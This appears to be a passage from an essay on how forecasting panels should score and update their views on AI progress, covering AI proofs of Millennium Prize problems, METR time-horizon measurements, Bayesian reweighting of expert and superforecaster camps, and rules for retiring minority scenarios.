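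AI then solved two of the problems within three months. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents found a case in which the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, break down. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* reports that the company checked the work in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

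Even so, LEAP's question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve "no". It counts a problem as solved when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognises the solution. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication, as MathWorld also notes. A solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. To count by the end of 2030, a solution has to be published in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028, and the institute then has to act quickly. The institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem it had previously accepted as solved.

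Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, found the two-year rule and put 2027 at 2%. If the answer is "no", his Brier score will be 0.0004. Someone who foresaw the proofs of 2026 but missed the rule and said 60% will score 0.36. The scores will be correct, but they will reward reading the rules more than understanding what AI could do.

We also can't tell how badly the panel underestimated AI in its 2030 medians. One panellist might have said 20% because she saw a 40% chance of a proof in time and a 50% chance that it would be recognised promptly. Another might have given the proof a 20% chance and assumed prompt recognition. The proofs would be much more surprising to the second panellist than to the first. Mayland himself said 40% for 2030, partly because Demis Hassabis had said in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems.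 That date was nearly right, although a rival company solved the problem first.

Other forecasters answered questions that sound almost the same. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast was December 2035, but that question requires an AI "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed paper. The Riemann proof would probably fail the first condition, because MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search. OpenAI's agents might meet both conditions once a journal publishes their result. A third question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), by the Metaculus user isinlor, drew 230 forecasters, who gave "yes" a 38% chance.

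A panel can avoid this confusion by asking separately whether a verified proof will exist, whether AI will have been essential to it, and whether the official body will recognise it. The first question can usually be answered years before the third, and its answer is more informative about AI.

### Forecasts that depend on a measuring instrument

LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizons should have been easier to score. METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve relating each AI model's success rate to task length. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts 80% success.

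When LEAP's survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. In May, Mythos Preview's result of just over 3 hours had already passed the public's median forecast for December (3 hours) and was close to those of experts (3.4) and superforecasters (3.5). The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for reaching an 8-hour horizon was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. At least on this measure, superforecasters were no longer more cautious than experts.

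The measurements are less exact than they appear when reported in hours and minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that fitting other reasonable curves would raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. A 100% increase would put the May result at over six hours, above all three groups' medians for the year. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the same result between about 1.3 and 7.1 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so a question about the rate of improvement would be safer than one about the level.

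Resolution rules must also allow for the possibility that the measuring organisation changes its methods or falls behind. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable and that it doesn't test every leading model. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake that had affected earlier results. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A panel should decide in advance which version of a figure counts and what happens if none is published.

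Benchmarks may also measure something other than what the scenario is about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data on work inside AI companies. An extrapolation puts the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, while Naam's ratios imply that the horizon for real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction, not a METR measurement, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a panel whose scenario is about AI taking over research should include at least one question about research as companies actually do it.

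Another LEAP forecast went out of date within weeks of the survey closing. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports. A quarter of superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030, and their view now looks more reasonable than it did. The experts were too cautious, but by less than the four-year gap suggests, because 33% meant five problems out of 15, and earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them.

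Forecasters can admit a mistake before the deadline. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed about 15 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five. With ten months left, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval for the new figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement alone could not establish whether the forecast was too conservative. Readers could check Cotra's judgement because the original numbers were public.

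### Moving weight between camps

Bayes' rule shows how far an outcome should move a panel towards the camp that expected it:

new odds = old odds × (probability camp A gave the outcome) / (probability camp B gave it)

Suppose that in 2022 a panel gave the experts' view of AI progress a weight of 20% and the superforecasters' view 80%, or odds of 1 to 4. The Olympiad result multiplies these odds by 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7, which brings them to 0.93 to 1 and raises the experts' weight to 48%. An organiser who keeps log scores can already calculate this ratio, because its natural logarithm (1.32) is the difference between the two groups' log scores on the question.

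All four results depended largely on how fast the same kind of AI model improved, so multiplying their ratios would wrongly treat them as independent. The product is about 65, which would raise the experts' weight to 94%. If each group had instead given one probability to a world of fast progress in which all four results were certain, the results together would count only once. Using the groups' average probabilities, the ratio would then be 24.6/9.7, or 2.5.

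| How the panel counts the evidence | Ratio in the experts' favour | Experts' weight, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad only | 3.7 | 48% |
| All four, with one shared cause | 2.5 | 39% |
| All four, with a correlation of 0.5 | 5.3 | 57% |
| All four, as if independent | 65 | 94% |

The third row uses the earlier formula for correlated panellists. Under that formula, four results with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.6 independent ones. Nobody knows the true correlation. A weight of around 50% is defensible, but 94% is not.

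The panel also has to count every resolved question on which the camps gave different probabilities, including the dull ones. If it updates only on results that made the news, it will always move towards the camp that expects newsworthy results. A surprise can't shift the weights if the camps gave it the same probability. Experts and superforecasters, for example, gave almost identical forecasts for a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, so a "yes" would show that both were too cautious without favouring either.

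Some questions can move the weights a long way in only one direction. One XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If the experts again start with a weight of 20%, a "yes" would raise it to 69%, while a "no" would lower it only to 19%. Because a single "no" barely lowers the weight of the group that gave an unlikely event the higher probability, one year without such an event is a poor reason to drop that group's scenario.

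### Why the update stops short of catastrophe

Suppose the panel now uses its new camp weights for every question. In the XPT, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. With weights of 20% for the experts and 80% for the superforecasters, the combined forecast is 4.1%. With the weights that follow the Olympiad result, it is 6.9%, so AI's success in a mathematics contest has raised the catastrophe forecast by more than half.

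The step is invalid because each camp holds at least two separate beliefs, one about how fast AI will improve and one about how dangerous powerful AI would be. The contest tested only the first. In the XPT, the correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-term risk were all close to zero, so short-run accuracy gives no reason to favour either camp's estimates of catastrophe.

Better evidence may not come soon. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes the field as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The 2023 adversarial collaboration tried to find such proxies through its cruxes, most of which resolve by 2030.

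News about AI progress can still justify raising a forecast of catastrophe if the forecaster thinks faster progress makes catastrophe more likely. The median expert in LEAP put the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If a member accepts those figures, ignores the moderate scenario and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, their overall risk estimate rises from 3.6% to 5.2%. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.2% either way has no reason to change that forecast. The panel should therefore weight views about progress separately from views about danger, and change each set of weights only on evidence that bears on it.

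### How little a quiet record shows

Suppose a dissenter says that a certain kind of AI disaster has a 10% chance on each of a series of independent questions, and it keeps not happening. After ten questions, the chance of seeing no disaster if the dissenter is right is still 35% (0.9¹⁰). It falls below 5%, a common threshold for calling a claim implausible, only after 29 questions. For a rate *p*, the number needed is the smallest *n* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ is below 0.05:

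| Claimed rate | Questions without the event |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the panel asks one question a year, testing the 10% claim takes 29 years. Asking all 29 questions in one year wouldn't fix this, because their outcomes would depend on the same models, companies and laws. If the correlation between outcomes were only 0.2, the 29 questions would provide about as much evidence as four independent ones.

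A panel can learn a little more by comparing the dissenter's forecast with a rival's. Suppose it gives 20% weight to the dissenter's disaster rate of 10% per question and 80% to a rival's rate of 1%. After 29 independent questions without a disaster, the dissenter's weight falls to 1.6%. A disaster on the next question would raise it to 14%. A long period without a disaster therefore justifies paying the scenario less attention, but the panel needs to be able to bring it back quickly.

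The same arithmetic makes bad scenarios hard to rule out, since someone can predict disaster for decades without ever being proved wrong. Dissenters therefore need to commit to early signs that should appear often if their scenario is right.

### Rules to set before the answers arrive

If a panel decides what an outcome means only after seeing it, each camp will tend to read it as supporting its own view. When the first forecasts come in, the organiser should write down the rules for changing a scenario's standing and name someone with no stake in the dispute to apply them.

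**Raising and lowering.** The panel should update both the forecasts and the camps' weights according to its conditional tree, unless members give a written reason to depart from it. In the panel of ten, a "yes" on the month-long project changes each side's forecast. It also raises the dissenters' weight from 20% to 32%, because they gave "yes" a 60% chance and the majority gave it 31%.

| | Before | After "yes" | After "no" |
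|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenters' weight | 20% | 32% | 13% |
| Panel's mean with the old weights | 11.6% | 19.6% | 2.7% |
| Panel's mean with the new weights | 11.6% | 28% | 1.8% |

A panel that keeps taking a plain average reacts too little to either answer. These weights apply only to this scenario. An organiser may want to limit how much one question can change the weights, since the 90% and 30% used in the tree were guesses.

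If a predicted sign hasn't appeared by the date the dissenters set, the panel has to count that against their scenario. If they then change the project's predicted success from 2027 to 2029, the panel should record the first version as a miss and enter the new one as a separate scenario with its own probability. Otherwise the dissenters could keep postponing the date without the scenario ever being scored as a miss.

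An organiser can merge two scenarios if they call for the same precautions and no question due before the next review would tell them apart. For example, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research through bigger versions of present systems might be merged with one in which it does so through a new method. If the two are mutually exclusive and have probabilities of 6% and 5%, the merged scenario starts at 11%. Members should then forecast it as a whole, because estimating the parts separately may have inflated the total (the unpacking effect). Since merged scenarios must call for the same precautions, an organiser can't fold an intelligence explosion in 2028 into a general category of rapid progress, where it would be lost. The organiser should keep the original descriptions on file in case a later question separates the scenarios.

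The panel should retire a scenario when its deadline passes or events rule it out. Otherwise, the panel should retire it only if, at two reviews in a row, its mean probability (with updated weights) is below the level at which the cheapest useful precaution is worth paying for, and no early sign is still pending. In the model entry, that level is 0.4%, the threshold for hiring inspectors. After a "no" in 2027, the eight would put the scenario at 0.3% and might want to drop it. The panel's mean would be 1.8%, so the scenario would stay, but it would no longer justify a licensing system, which needs more than 10%.

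Using the mean protects a small camp without giving any one member a veto. A dissenter who never lowers a forecast will carry less weight each time a predicted sign fails to appear. The threshold also depends on the stakes, so the panel can drop a harmless scenario at 1% and keep a catastrophic one at 0.5%.

Retired scenarios belong in an archive, each listed with one event that would bring it back. Members could give one forecast a year on each archived scenario. This would take a few minutes and make the panel less likely to lose a good idea permanently, as Zollman's scientists did.

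### The minorities who were wrong

People remember Marshall and Warren, who were right about ulcers, and forget most of the researchers whose unpopular theories failed. Forecasters who gave AI a good chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 will likewise be remembered better than those who expected cheap green hydrogen by 2024. A panel that judges its dissenters by the famous cases will therefore trust them too much. Counting how often the dissenters' scenarios happen would make the panel trust them too little, because a scenario accurately given a 30% chance will still fail to happen most of the time.

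A complete record avoids both errors. Suppose a panel has kept 40 minority scenarios over the years. The majority gave each one 2%, the dissenters gave each one 30%, and five of them happened, or 12.5%. The table also scores a mean that gives the dissenters a weight of 20%:

| | Forecast | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 2% | 0.120 | 0.51 |
| Dissenters | 30% | 0.140 | 0.46 |
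| Weighted mean | 7.6% | 0.112 | 0.39 |

The dissenters overestimated the probability of their scenarios by a factor of more than two, and the majority underestimated it by a factor of six. The majority has the better Brier score, but the dissenters have the better log score, which penalizes near-zero forecasts more heavily. The weighted mean scores better than both under either rule. Judging the dissenters fairly requires all 40 scenarios, because the five successes alone would suggest that they should have said 100%, and the 35 failures alone would suggest leaving the dissenters out of future forecasts.
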